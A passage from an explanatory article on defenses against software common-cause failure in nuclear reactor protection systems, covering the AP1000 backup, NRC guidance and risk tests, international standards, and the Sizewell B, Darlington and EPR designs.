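The AP1000's backup covers more than the 1984 rule requires. It starts the reactor's passive cooling equipment, which relies mainly on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists four conditions that make it act automatically:

| Condition | Reactor and turbine trip | Other automatic actions |
|---|---|---|
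| Low water level in a steam generator | Yes | Start the heat exchanger that removes decay heat; open the core makeup tanks, which add water to the reactor; stop the coolant pumps |
| Low water level in the pressurizer | Yes | Open the core makeup tanks; stop the coolant pumps |
| High temperature in the hot leg, the pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor | Yes | Start the heat exchanger |
| High temperature in the containment | No | Close selected pipes through the containment wall; start containment cooling |

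The main protection system has 19 automatic reactor trips, but the backup has three. None of the three is triggered by neutron flux, so the backup responds to a sudden rise in power only after the rise has affected the coolant or the steam generators. The designers used risk estimates to choose the backup's functions and did not try to duplicate the whole protection system.

The main system shuts down the reactor by opening the reactor trip breakers, which releases the control rods. The backup releases the rods by opening the field breakers of the motor-generator sets that supply their electricity, so it would work even if every reactor trip breaker stuck closed, as both did at Salem.

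The main and backup systems use separate sensors, power supplies and displays. Westinghouse also requires different circuit boards, algorithms, program structure and operating systems if the backup has software. The Chinese AP1000 units at Sanmen and Haiyang use FPGAs for the backup, with no microprocessor or operating system.

The acceptance test for the circuit boards is looser than this list suggests. The boards need to differ in only one of design, component types or manufacturer. Two brands of nearly the same board could therefore pass, although Preckshot gives that little credit. The software requirements are stricter, because inspectors must confirm that all the listed elements differ.

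The tests also check that the backup does not depend on the system it backs up. Technicians disconnect the main protection system from power, feed real or simulated signals to the backup and confirm that the field breakers open. For the manual controls, they also disable the outputs of the backup's automatic logic to show that the operators' switches work without either set of electronics.

### Voting, setpoints and delays

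The AP1000's main system trips the reactor if any two of four channels agree. The backup has only two automatic subsystems, and both must agree. They must also send power to the equipment to make it act, so a power failure does not trip the reactor by mistake, but it does disable the automatic backup.

These choices reduce false actions but make the backup more likely to miss a real demand. Suppose that each subsystem sends a false signal once in 10 years, that technicians clear it within 8 hours, and that each subsystem misses 1 real demand in 100. If their faults are independent, the two ways of combining them give these results:

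| Arrangement | False action | Missed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Either subsystem can act alone | Once in 5 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both must agree | About once in 55,000 years | 2 in 100 |

The second figure for false actions is probably too optimistic for real equipment, because a defect in both subsystems could make both produce the same false signal.

The designers also set the backup's limits and time delays so that it acts only if the main system has failed to control the plant. Otherwise, a slight difference between two sensors could make the backup act before the main system during an ordinary disturbance.

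The feedwater example from the discussion of D3 assessments shows how much separation this takes. The main system trips the reactor when 140 tonnes of water remain in the steam generators, and the backup acts 10 seconds after the water falls to 100 tonnes. Boiling removes 2 tonnes per second, so the main system has 30 seconds to act before the backup does, 20 from the difference between the setpoints and 10 from the delay.

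If each measurement could be wrong by 10 tonnes, the main system might act at 130 tonnes and the backup might respond at 110, which would still give the main system 20 seconds. If the backup's error went the other way, it would respond at 90 tonnes and trip the reactor with 70 tonnes left instead of the expected 80. A larger separation would prevent more false trips but leave less water after a real failure, so the accident analysis has to use the latest time the backup might act.

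### The certification renewed in 2026

These details come from Revision 19 of the design document, which the NRC certified in 2011. In October 2026 the NRC renewed the certification through 2066 and updated it with lessons from the two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia (gHale, *Reactor Design Certification Updated by NRC*, 2026). The update is based on Revision 20, which includes changes made during construction and departures the agency had already approved (NRC, *Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment*, 2026).

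At least one approved change concerned the backup. The NRC's *Issuance of License Amendment for Vogtle Units 3 and 4 No. 50* (2016) covers "Diverse Actuation System (DAS) Cabinet Changes" for both units. The owner also needed an exemption from the certified design, and the Federal Register (2016) published that exemption. The cabinets in a future AP1000 may therefore differ from those in Revision 19. gHale's account of the renewal does not suggest any change in the backup's functions or voting logic, but it only briefly summarizes nearly 200 amendments.

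### When operators can be the backup

The NRC's policy accepts manual action as the diverse means if operators can act in time. To show this, the applicant compares the time available with the time required. The accident analysis gives the time available, which runs from the start of the event until the plant would exceed its limits. The time required is how long a crew needs to notice the problem, work out what to do, act and confirm that the action worked.

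Applicants first estimate how long a manual action takes by breaking it into tasks, then test the estimate with walkthroughs or partial simulations. Trained crews then perform the action in a full control-room simulator, and each crew must finish within the time available with some margin. After the equipment enters service, the owner must make sure that changes to procedures, training or displays do not undermine the result.

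In BTP 7-19, the NRC staff require evidence that a manual action is feasible and reliable. One fast run by one crew would show only that the action is feasible. The operators' displays and controls must also be unlikely to be affected by the same common-cause failure, and the equipment must be accessible and working under accident conditions. Accessibility is harder to show for a switch outside the control room, because an accident may block the route to it.

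In the feedwater example, if the backup only trips the reactor, the steam generators run dry after about 23 minutes unless operators start the auxiliary pumps. Suppose a crew needs 2 minutes to notice the falling level, 5 to follow the procedure, and 3 to start the pumps and confirm the flow. These steps take 10 minutes, leaving a margin of about 13 minutes. Without an automatic trip, the crew would have only 100 seconds, which is too short for these steps.

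Under earlier NRC guidance, including the 2012 revision of BTP 7-19, the staff would review an action more closely if the margin between the time available and the time required was less than 30 minutes. The 13-minute margin in the example would have led to a closer review but would not have ruled out manual action. Revision 9 includes no 30-minute figure in its criteria for operator action and allows reviewers to use risk information to decide how much human-factors review is needed.

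The NRC benchmark's 30-minute margin was the time left over after manual action, whereas KEPCO and KHNP's analysis assumed that operators take no action for the first 30 minutes. A plant with 35 minutes available and 10 required would leave enough time under the KEPCO and KHNP assumption but have a margin of only 25 minutes.

A software common-cause failure can make the operators' job harder than a simulator exercise suggests. At Salem, an alert operator only had to press a familiar switch. If a software failure also corrupts displays, the crew must decide which readings to believe before it can act, so validation exercises should include misleading indications as well as missing automatic actions.

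### Diverse controls in the control room

The fourth point of the Commission's policy requires displays and controls in the main control room that do not depend on the digital protection system. Operators must be able to use them to start a whole safety function, without operating each pump and valve separately, and to monitor whether it is working. This requirement applies whether or not the plant needs an automatic backup. The same controls can serve as the diverse backup if operators have enough time to act.

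The NRC staff give five examples of critical safety functions for present light-water reactors. The AP1000's backup panel has 13 manual functions, which cover all five:

| Critical safety function | Examples of AP1000 backup controls | Related displays |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the nuclear reaction | Reactor trip | Voltage of the control rod generators |
| Removal of heat from the core | Decay heat exchanger | Steam generator level, hot leg temperature |
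| Amount of reactor coolant | Core makeup tanks, valves that lower reactor pressure, water injection | Pressurizer level, temperature at the core exit |
| Isolation of the containment | Closure of selected pipes | Containment temperature |
| Integrity of the containment | Containment cooling, hydrogen igniters | Containment temperature, temperature at the core exit |

The panel's switches connect directly to the equipment and bypass the electronics of both automatic systems, although the policy does not require direct wiring. In its 2012 guidance, the NRC said an owner could satisfy the fourth point by keeping the plant's old analog displays and controls. This might not work if the new digital platform supplied the signals to the old displays, because the displays would then show any errors in those signals.

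IEEE 603 separately requires safety-grade manual controls that can start the protective actions of each division. A switch that sends its command through the protection computers could meet that standard but not the Commission's policy. A plant may therefore need two sets of manual controls, or one set that meets both requirements.

Other types of reactor may have different critical functions. The 2023 policy allows a different approach to the fourth point for comparably safe designs, and a reactor that shuts down and cools itself without any command might qualify.

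### The drawbacks of a backup

A backup can cause accidents by acting when it should not. An unnecessary reactor trip interrupts power generation and puts demands on the cooling equipment. Mistakenly opening the valves that lower the AP1000's reactor pressure would be worse, because it would cause a loss of coolant. The backup lets operators open these valves but does not open them automatically. Once the backup starts any action, it completes that action, and operators must deliberately return the equipment to normal.

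Testing a backup system takes staff time and temporarily removes its protection. Technicians can test the AP1000's backup while the plant runs, but they bypass its normal actuation function so that the test does not trip the reactor. A maintenance error could leave the bypass in place, and because the backup normally does nothing, the plant could run for a long time before anyone noticed.

A second system also adds complexity where the two systems connect. Both usually operate the same valves and pumps, and the priority logic that settles conflicting commands has to allow for equipment with more than one safe state. For example, an auxiliary feedwater valve should open to cool the reactor but close if the steam generator it feeds has a broken pipe, so a rule that always favors opening the valve would sometimes be wrong. If both systems send their commands through identical priority modules,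 a defect in those modules could defeat both systems.

The backup does not have to meet the same quality standards as the system it backs up. The AP1000's main protection cabinets must keep working through the earthquake the plant is designed to withstand. Westinghouse requires the backup to tolerate electrical interference, heat and humidity, but its list of certified features for the backup includes no earthquake requirement. The backup's design process also allows commercial off-the-shelf hardware and software. The NRC considers extra quality measures unnecessary for existing control systems in continuous use, such as the one that regulates steam generator level, but applicants must show that standby equipment will work reliably.

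According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), countries generally agree that diverse actuation systems can cope with specific events if the protection system fails, but they take different approaches to classifying these systems for safety and to choosing between analog and programmable technology.

A modest backup can help a great deal. Suppose a common-cause failure disables the main system on 1 demand in 10,000 and the backup fails on 2 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail on only 2 demands in a million. Making the backup ten times more reliable would reduce this to 2 in 10 million, a much smaller absolute gain than adding the backup in the first place. But an earthquake could both trigger a defect in the main system and damage the backup, so the failures would be related. Spending more on the backup's quality matters most for events that could affect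 both systems.

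## Meeting the requirement without a diverse backup

An applicant can avoid building a diverse backup by showing that the design rules out a common-cause failure, that the plant can tolerate one, or that such a failure would add too little risk to matter. BTP 7-19 has a separate test for each argument, and an applicant may use different arguments for different parts of one system.

### Diversity inside the system

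The applicant can build diversity into the protection system itself, either within each division or between divisions. The NRC staff will drop software common-cause failure from the analysis if each diverse portion can perform every safety function alone. The portions must not share a power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could stop a safety function. They also must not share an engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect both. Each portion must be reliable under accident conditions, and technicians must test it periodically.

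Suppose that two of a plant's four divisions use computers of make A, the other two use make B, and any two votes trip the reactor. If a defect stops both A divisions from voting, the two B divisions can still trip the reactor. But if technicians have bypassed one B division for maintenance, only one vote remains and the reactor does not trip.

The applicant could instead put both makes in every division and let either one cast the division's vote. A defect that stopped A from signaling would then leave all four votes available, but a defect that made A send false signals would trip the reactor. An unnecessary trip is usually tolerable. The same arrangement would be dangerous if it controlled valves that release coolant to lower reactor pressure, so the staff also require enough diversity to account for spurious operation.

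Two programs written from one specification would have trouble passing the test, because the staff list identical requirements in redundant divisions as a source of vulnerability. Experiments on separately written programs support that concern.

### Complete testing

The staff also accept testing as proof that no latent defect remains, but only if it covers every combination and sequence of inputs. The order of inputs doesn't matter for a device without memory. The response of a device with memory depends on what it has stored, and its input sequences can be any length, so engineers can't test them all. They can instead test every input from every internal state, if they know all the states and can set them.

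The number of cases is the number of possible inputs multiplied by the number of internal states. In these examples, a test rig runs 1,000 cases per second:

| Device | Possible inputs | Internal states | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with four channel signals and four bypass switches | 256 | 1 | 256 | Under a second |
| The same voter, which also remembers that it has tripped | 256 | 2 | 512 | Half a second |
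| The same voter with a 10-second timer that counts in hundredths | 256 | 2,000 | 512,000 | 9 minutes |
| Filter that averages a new sensor reading with the last four | 4,096 | 281 trillion | 1.15 billion billion | 37 million years |

The filter does a simple calculation on one sensor's readings, but it has to store four of them, each with 4,096 possible values. A controller with one kilobyte of working memory could in principle be in any of 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. Most of those states would never occur, but the engineers would have to prove which ones.

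A defect can also add a state the engineers did not list, such as a counter overflow after months of operation. The tested device must accurately represent the installed one, so a later change to the program could undermine the proof.

Complete testing therefore suits small devices with a few on/off inputs and little memory, not a whole reactor trip system. The priority modules that settle conflicting commands from the main and backup systems may qualify, which would help because both systems often rely on them. The staff allow engineers to skip testing unused inputs if the system can force them to a defined safe state.

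### Other design techniques

The industry often calls features that prevent or limit a common-cause failure "defensive measures". EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010) was about combining them with diversity.

The NRC staff give the example of a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software. A working program resets the timer at short intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and puts the equipment into its safe state, for example by cutting power to the control rods. The timer cannot detect a program that keeps running but calculates the wrong answer.

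An applicant who relies on such a technique must identify which causes of failure it addresses, explain how it prevents them or limits their effects, and describe how to show that it works. If the NRC has already approved the technique, reviewers mainly check that the applicant uses it for the approved purpose and under the approved conditions.

A defensive measure can introduce defects of its own. BTP 7-19 lists automatic self-tests among the features that strengthen defense in depth, but at Turkey Point the self-test stopped the redundant controllers from responding to a demand.

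### Consequences the plant can tolerate

An applicant may leave a vulnerability in place if the plant would stay within the radiation and barrier limits without the lost function. A plant might pass this test for a given accident if the reactor's power falls by itself as the coolant heats up. The imaginary plant in the feedwater example would fail it, because its steam generators run dry 100 seconds after the pumps stop if nothing trips the reactor.

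The applicant has to make this argument for each accident separately. If one accident exceeds the limits, the applicant needs another solution for the function that should have controlled it.

The staff also consider, case by case, other reasons for leaving a vulnerability uncorrected. For example, an applicant might argue that operators would notice a leak in a large pipe before it broke. Reviewers would then look at the pipe's design, how cracks grow in it, the leak detection equipment and the operators' procedures.

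### Putting the failure into the risk model

The 2023 policy also allows an applicant to show that a common-cause failure is not risk significant. The applicant starts with the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which must meet the NRC's quality guidance, and adds the failure to it. The applicant can model the digital system in detail or, more simply, add a surrogate event, a single entry in the model that disables everything the real failure could disable.

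The model must include the failure's effect on operators as well as equipment. A new digital alarm system, for example, might not control any safety equipment, but its failure could leave operators unaware that they need to act. The applicant can assume that the operators never act, or can justify a new estimate of how often they would fail to act.

The applicant then calculates how much the failure raises two annual frequencies. Core damage frequency is how often accidents would damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is how often they would release large amounts of radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby. In the simplest calculation, the applicant assumes that the common-cause failure is certain and compares the result with a baseline in which it never happens:

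Added core damage frequency = frequency of events that need the function × probability of the common-cause failure × probability that all other equipment and operators fail

The failure is not risk significant if it adds less than 1 in a million per year to the core damage frequency and less than 1 in 10 million per year to the large early release frequency. These limits match Region III, the lowest of three regions in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to risk-informed changes. For core damage, Region II covers increases from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 per year, and Region I covers larger increases.

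The following figures are for an imaginary plant. In each row, a certain common-cause failure disables one function in every division.

| Function lost | Events that need it, per year | Probability that everything else fails | Added core damage, per year | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Loss of feedwater: 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 in a million | I |
| Automatic start of emergency cooling | Small pipe breaks: 5 in 10,000; large breaks: 2 in a million | Small: 1 in 1,000; large: certain | 2.5 in a million | II |
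| Automatic switch to a second water source for emergency cooling | The same pipe breaks | Small: 1 in 1,000; large: 1 in 100 | 0.52 in a million | III |

The third function passes the core damage test because operators have plenty of time to switch the water source by hand. The staff accept standard design and checking processes as sufficient for failures in Region III. The function must also pass the release test, which it would fail if more than about a fifth of the added core damage accidents led to a large early release. That could happen if the same defect also stopped the containment from closing.

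The other two failures are risk significant. The applicant would have to show that other measures adequately prevent or mitigate them, with stronger proof for the reactor trip than for emergency cooling. Otherwise the policy requires a diverse means.

If all three functions ran on one platform, a single defect might disable them together. The applicant would then have to model the combined failure, which would add at least as much risk as losing reactor trip alone. Modeling each function's failure separately could make a failure of the digital system look much less serious than it is.

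The calculation also depends on the rest of the risk model. The staff warn that some models leave out parts of the digital system or the connections between systems. A low result is not enough by itself, because the staff also want adequate safety margins and defense in depth.

### The missing probability

Assuming the failure is certain avoids estimating how often software fails, but it overstates the risk by an unknown amount. The imaginary plant's emergency cooling function would pass the core damage test if the probability of the common-cause failure were below 4 in 10. Reactor trip would need a probability below 1 in 100.

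Neither figure seems ambitious, since engineers at Sizewell B ran enough tests to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Revision 9 of BTP 7-19 allows a "conservative value less than 1" but gives no method for deriving one. The applicant must show that defense in depth remains adequate and examine how the assumed value affects the uncertainty of the result.

Operating experience provides limited evidence of software reliability. Suppose 50 reactors ran identical protection software and each needed it once a year. After 10 years without a failure, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 6 demands in 1,000. That would be enough for these hypothetical reactors, but real plants run different programs and modify them. Most real demands also come from ordinary disturbances, which may never trigger a defect that appears only in a rare accident.

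*Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) uses operating data to support reliability and risk assessments for the NRC. The letter-grade method for estimating beta would not be enough to estimate how often common-cause failures occur, because analysts would also need to know how often the software in one channel fails.

### Hazard analysis

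The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) has proposed a different approach, built on a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Preckshot's method assumes that identical blocks fail and asks what is left. STPA looks for the particular ways in which a system could cause harm, in four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, such as a release of radioactive material, and the plant conditions that could lead to them.
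2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, including the operators.
3. They identify commands that would be unsafe in some situation, including necessary commands that never arrive.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command and choose measures to prevent it, detect it or recover from it.

At Turkey Point, the unsafe command would have been a missing start signal to the emergency equipment. An analyst looking for causes might have asked what happens if a demand arrives during a self-test. The designers had considered that case, but the code meant to handle it had a bug, and finding it would also have required testing that code.

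NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021) combined STPA with the plant's risk model. Analysts assume that the digital system fails completely and calculate the added risk. The added risk sets a risk reduction objective, the improvement needed to make the failure insignificant. Analysts then score the proposed measures against a benchmark that depends on the objective. If the added risk exceeds the method's upper limit, the owner has to change the design.

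The measures may include diversity but do not have to. NEI acknowledged that this approach did not fully conform to the 1993 policy and recommended changing the policy.

After the Commission did so, NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) presented the approach as a new type of D3 assessment. It relies on two EPRI procedures:

- Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS) identifies the unsafe commands and sets a target for reducing their risk. An unsafe command counts as a common-cause failure if it could occur in several redundant parts of the system and affect core damage or large early releases.
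- Digital Reliability Analysis Methodology (DRAM) identifies scenarios that could produce those failures and assigns measures in proportion to the risk.

Each applicant would add evidence from its own system to complete the argument.

This approach may reveal mistakes that a diverse backup would share, such as a requirement that is wrong for both systems. It also helps engineers decide where to focus. However, analysts have to think of a scenario before they can defend against it. A diverse backup can protect against a defect that nobody imagined, if the backup does not share it.

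The NRC has accepted hazard analysis as a tool, but not as proof that nothing is missing. BTP 7-19 mentions STPA as one way to find design errors. But if an applicant relies on a hazard analysis to identify the causes of failure, reviewers must find it "sufficiently correct and complete". They must also consider whether the assessment protects against defects that design analysis cannot identify, a condition that is hard to meet even with a long list of scenarios.

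The agency's research staff had already studied how to judge such analyses, at the request of the office that reviewed new reactors. In the NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, they traced many of the difficulties to weaknesses in engineering organizations and processes, which an analysis of the equipment alone could miss.

BTP 7-19 does not list NEI's guidance among its relevant documents, although the staff issued Revision 9 ten months after NEI's 2023 draft. In March 2026, the NRC released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

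### Changes without prior approval

The owner of an operating plant may not need to submit an assessment. Under 10 CFR 50.59, owners can make some changes without the NRC's approval after evaluating them against the regulation's criteria. One criterion is whether the change could cause equipment to malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis report. A software failure that disables several redundant devices at once could have such a result, so owners were unsure when they could install digital equipment without approval.

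The NRC's earlier guidance, Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, endorsed an industry report written in 2001. In May 2018, the NRC (2018) added Supplement 1, which explains how an owner can use a qualitative assessment to show that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely. According to NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, the supplement took more than three years of work with the industry and over 50 public meetings.

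The likelihood of a common-cause failure is "sufficiently low" if it is much lower than that of the other kinds of failure that the safety analysis report considers. The owner bases this judgment on the system's design features, the quality of the design process and operating experience with the equipment. Failure analyses must support the conclusion, but the owner does not need to calculate a probability.

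Suppose an owner wants to put identical digital controllers in two redundant control-room chillers. The owner might show that the controllers are simple, are not connected to each other, came from a sound design process and have run reliably for years elsewhere. If this evidence shows that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely, the owner does not have to treat it as a new kind of malfunction. If the change also meets the other criteria, the owner can install the controllers without prior approval.

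The supplement was not intended for replacing the reactor protection system or the engineered safety features actuation system, or for changing their internal logic. The draft revision of November 2026, under docket NRC-2026-5248, would remove the wording that some owners read as prohibiting such changes. Headwaters Wire reported that the NRC wants to give owners a clearer path to digital upgrades of their more important systems. The draft would also encourage owners to use the latest applicable guidance. The NRC evaluated the 2001 industry report against a 1997 review plan.

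The notice, FR Doc. 2026-23629, was published on November 20 and allowed 30 days for comments. The staff will consider the comments before deciding whether to issue the revision, so the draft does not yet change the guidance.

The revision could make the two routes inconsistent. In BTP 7-19, the staff call the qualitative assessment a less rigorous method and accept it as grounds for excluding a common-cause failure only in systems of lower or lowest safety significance. An owner who submitted a new reactor trip system for approval therefore could not rely on it alone, but one who replaced the same system under section 50.59 might try to, unless the final guidance requires more for such systems. NEI intended its 2021 method for license amendment requests, not for changes under section 50.59.

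The owner would still have to meet every criterion in the regulation, which is harder for a trip system than for a chiller. Existing diverse equipment might help by letting the plant cope with the failure in a way the safety analysis already covers.

Risk calculations may also play a larger part in these decisions. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses, with clarifications, an industry method for evaluating changes by their risk instead of by the criteria in section 50.59. The licensing package proposed in July would let owners use quantitative risk results under section 50.59 itself. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Under either method, the owner would choose a figure for the probability of software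 failure before any NRC reviewer saw it.

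## Requirements in other countries and international standards

The NRC compared its methods with those of foreign regulators, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). It found that foreign regulators also want protection against common-cause failure but accept different kinds of proof that a plant has enough. The main difference concerns software reliability. Several foreign regulators limit the reliability an owner may claim for any one computer-based system, which often makes a second system necessary. The NRC instead assumes that the system has failed and examines what happens to the plant.

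### International standards

The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* sets basic requirements for plant design. Designers must consider common-cause failures, including those from software in computer-based equipment, when they decide how much diversity, redundancy, separation and independence a plant needs. If they cannot show with high confidence that equipment for an essential safety function is reliable enough, they must provide a diverse means of performing that function, whatever the consequences of the equipment failing.

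The IAEA's companion guide SSG-39, *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends ways to meet these requirements. It covers equipment from sensors to the devices that operate pumps and valves.

The IAEA must follow its own safety standards in its programs. National regulators are the main users of the standards, and a plant owner must follow them only if national law or the regulator requires it. In a separate report on diverse actuation systems, the IAEA acknowledged that countries have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate.

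The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes more detailed standards. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Three of them matter most here:

- IEC 62340 deals with common-cause failure in systems that perform "category A" functions, the most important for safety. The IEC (2007) requires designers to make such failures less likely and also to provide independent systems that can overcome one.
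- IEC 60880 covers the software for category A functions, from the requirements to operation. The IEC (2006) intended it to produce highly reliable software, so it mainly helps to prevent defects.
- IEC 61513 covers the overall arrangement of a plant's instruments and controls. The IEC (2026) wants engineers to derive the requirements for each system from the plant's safety goals.

iTeh Standards' *EN 62340* (2010), a summary of the European edition of the first standard, lists functional diversity among the defenses. It also mentions avoiding dependence on dates and messages from outside the system. Such a dependence could make every channel fail together, for example if none of them can process a particular date. Owners of existing plants may apply a subset of the requirements if they can justify it.

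The IEC has revised some of these documents recently. The third edition of IEC 61513 replaced the 2011 edition in June 2026. A new version of IEC 60880, written jointly with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, reached the IEC's final approval stage in January 2026. The IEC wanted the new version to reflect advances in software engineering and align with SSG-39. The joint standard would not be binding in the United States unless the NRC adopted it. IEC 62340 has not changed since 2007.

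### Common positions of regulators

Regulators also publish joint documents on how they review software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) comes from 11 regulators and technical support organizations in Belgium, Britain, Canada, China, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Sweden. The document uses "shall" for positions that all 11 accept and "should" for practices that most of them support.

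The document has no legal force of its own. The task force says it is not a standard and does not replace national policy, although members routinely use it in their reviews. NRC staff have attended the meetings since 2009, and the agency publishes the document as a technical reference but does not endorse it for use in its own regulation.

NRC staff take a more favorable view of a 2013 common position on software failures, which they helped to write. In the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, they told a reader who asked why the guide cited only American sources that it was consistent with the 2013 position and that one of the guide's references drew on international standards.

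The task force's positions on diversity are stricter than American guidance in some respects. Designers must use functional diversity whenever possible and must justify a decision not to use diversity at all. If they use two software-based systems to perform functions originally assigned to one, both normally belong to the same safety class, whereas the NRC accepts a lower-class backup if it is good enough to perform the function.

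The task force also warns about "smart" sensors, which contain their own processors. If the main system and its backup use the same sensor model, both depend on the same software. One such sensor contained about 16,000 lines of code for measuring and another 100,000 for communicating with other equipment.

### How a reliability limit leads to a second system

The task force's position on reliability applies where regulators or owners set targets as probabilities. Members must use "extreme caution" with any claim that a single software-based system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. Such claims are not banned outright, but supporting one would take an impractical number of tests, so the position works much like a limit.

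Suppose that a regulator wants each type of event, combined with a failure of automatic protection, to occur less than once in 10 million years. The owner may claim a failure rate of no better than 1 in 10,000 for the main protection system. The frequency of the event then determines whether that system is enough:

| Event | Frequency per year | Failure rate that would meet the target | Event with main system failed, per year | Second system may fail in at most |
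|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feedwater | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 of those cases |
| Less common disturbance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 of those cases |
| Rare disturbance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | No second system needed |
| Small pipe break | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 5 in 100 million | No second system needed |

For the loss of feedwater, the main system would have to be 100 times more reliable than the owner is allowed to claim. Improving the same software would not help, because the limit on the claim applies however good the software is. The owner needs a second system or some other way to cope with the event.

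The last column covers only the demands on which the main system has failed. If the second system failed on 2% of those, as the second program did on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the owner would miss the feedwater target by a factor of two.

The task force therefore wants conservative targets for combinations of computer-based systems. It also rules out meeting a target by combining several unreliable systems, such as using four that each fail on 1 demand in 10 instead of one that fails on 1 in 10,000. It recommends that designers consider a simple second system that doesn't use a computer, which removes most of the doubt about shared software.

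The 2026 revision updated seven chapters, but not those on diversity and reliability. The task force says its positions still apply when nuclear plants use artificial intelligence, including machine learning. An owner who put a machine-learning program into a protection system would therefore face the same limit.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a Westinghouse reactor in England, began commercial service in 1995 as one of the first reactors with highly integrated digital protection. British regulators were worried about common-cause failure in its software and, as Wood and colleagues recount in the NRC's study of diversity strategies, used a special risk-based procedure to assess it. They concluded that the plant needed a second protection system to cover every event expected more than once in 1,000 years.

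This threshold matches the table's third row. If an event occurs once in 1,000 years and the system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the event and the failure coincide once in 10 million years. The table's target is illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why the second system covers only frequent events.

The regulators also required the second system to use thoroughly different technology from the main one. The designers chose Laddic, a type of logic that sends pulses of current through magnetic cores. It had a long record in Britain's gas-cooled reactors, whereas there was very little experience with digital protection systems. Laddic also required different design methods and specialists. A British company built the second system, and Westinghouse built the main one.

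Each of the two systems has four channels and trips the reactor when two of them vote for a trip. Both systems belong to the highest safety class, and no data link connects them. They use sensors and trip breakers from different suppliers. The second system can also cut power to the equipment that holds the control rods, so it does not rely entirely on its own breakers.

The main system has some diversity of its own, because each channel has two groups of computers that respond to different measurements of the same event. But both groups run on the same Westinghouse platform, so this arrangement could not replace the second system.

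The safety case does not rely on the second system for rarer accidents. For a large pipe break, it relies on the main system's software and on the rarity of such breaks.

The Temelín plant in the Czech Republic used the Sizewell design as a model when it replaced the controls of its Russian-designed reactors. Like Sizewell, it has a second protection system for events expected more than once in 1,000 years. Temelín's second system uses another microprocessor platform instead of magnetic logic, which is a weaker form of diversity than Sizewell's. Two divisions of Westinghouse supplied the two systems, using different processors, programming languages and design teams.

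### Darlington

Each of the four reactors at Canada's Darlington plant has two complete shutdown systems. Either system can shut down the reactor in less than two seconds in response to any event in the safety analysis, and neither is a backup to the other. The first two reactors, which entered service in 1990, were the first of Canada's CANDU type with fully digital instruments and controls.

The first system stops the nuclear reaction by dropping solid rods into the reactor, and the second by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator, the heavy water that slows the neutrons.

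The first system uses General Automation computers programmed in Fortran, and the second uses Digital Equipment Corporation computers programmed in Pascal. Separate teams at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited developed the two systems. Each system has three channels and trips when two of them trip. In the first system, any two tripped channels are enough, while in the second, both must trip on the same measurement.

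The arrangement is much more complete than Sizewell's because it covers every event, but both of its systems depend on software and they share many trip conditions. Wherever possible, each system has two different measurements for each event, but the two systems differ in what they measure in only a few cases. A wrong limit on a shared measurement would affect both systems, and the second measurement in each would have to detect the event.

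### The EPR

Regulators in several countries reviewed the same basic design, the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor from the French company AREVA. Finland's regulator, STUK, raised questions about the reactor's control systems in December 2008. In April 2009, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) raised a formal objection that could have prevented approval. HSE's letter *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009) records the objection.

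On November 2, 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). Their main concern was that the reactor's control and safety systems were not independent enough. They found "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the two, so one fault might disable both.

The regulators expected similar solutions but accepted that each country might back up the safety systems in its own way, provided the level of safety was equally high. AREVA and the companies that planned to operate the reactors agreed to change the design. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, AREVA pointed out that no one had questioned the actual safety of the reactor. The changes were harder to make in Finland and France, where construction was already well advanced.

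In Britain, AREVA and the French utility EDF agreed to add a hardwired backup to the EPR's digital systems. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) closed its objection in November 2010, although some actions remained (Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue* quotes the HSE's letter to the companies). AREVA and EDF's *General architecture of the Instrumentation & Control systems* (2012) describes the resulting design, including a non-computerized backup, and has a table of each system's safety class and reliability.

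The EPR at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland has several layers of protection. The NRC's study described the design as it stood around 2010, before the designers had settled every detail:

| System | Technology | What it does |
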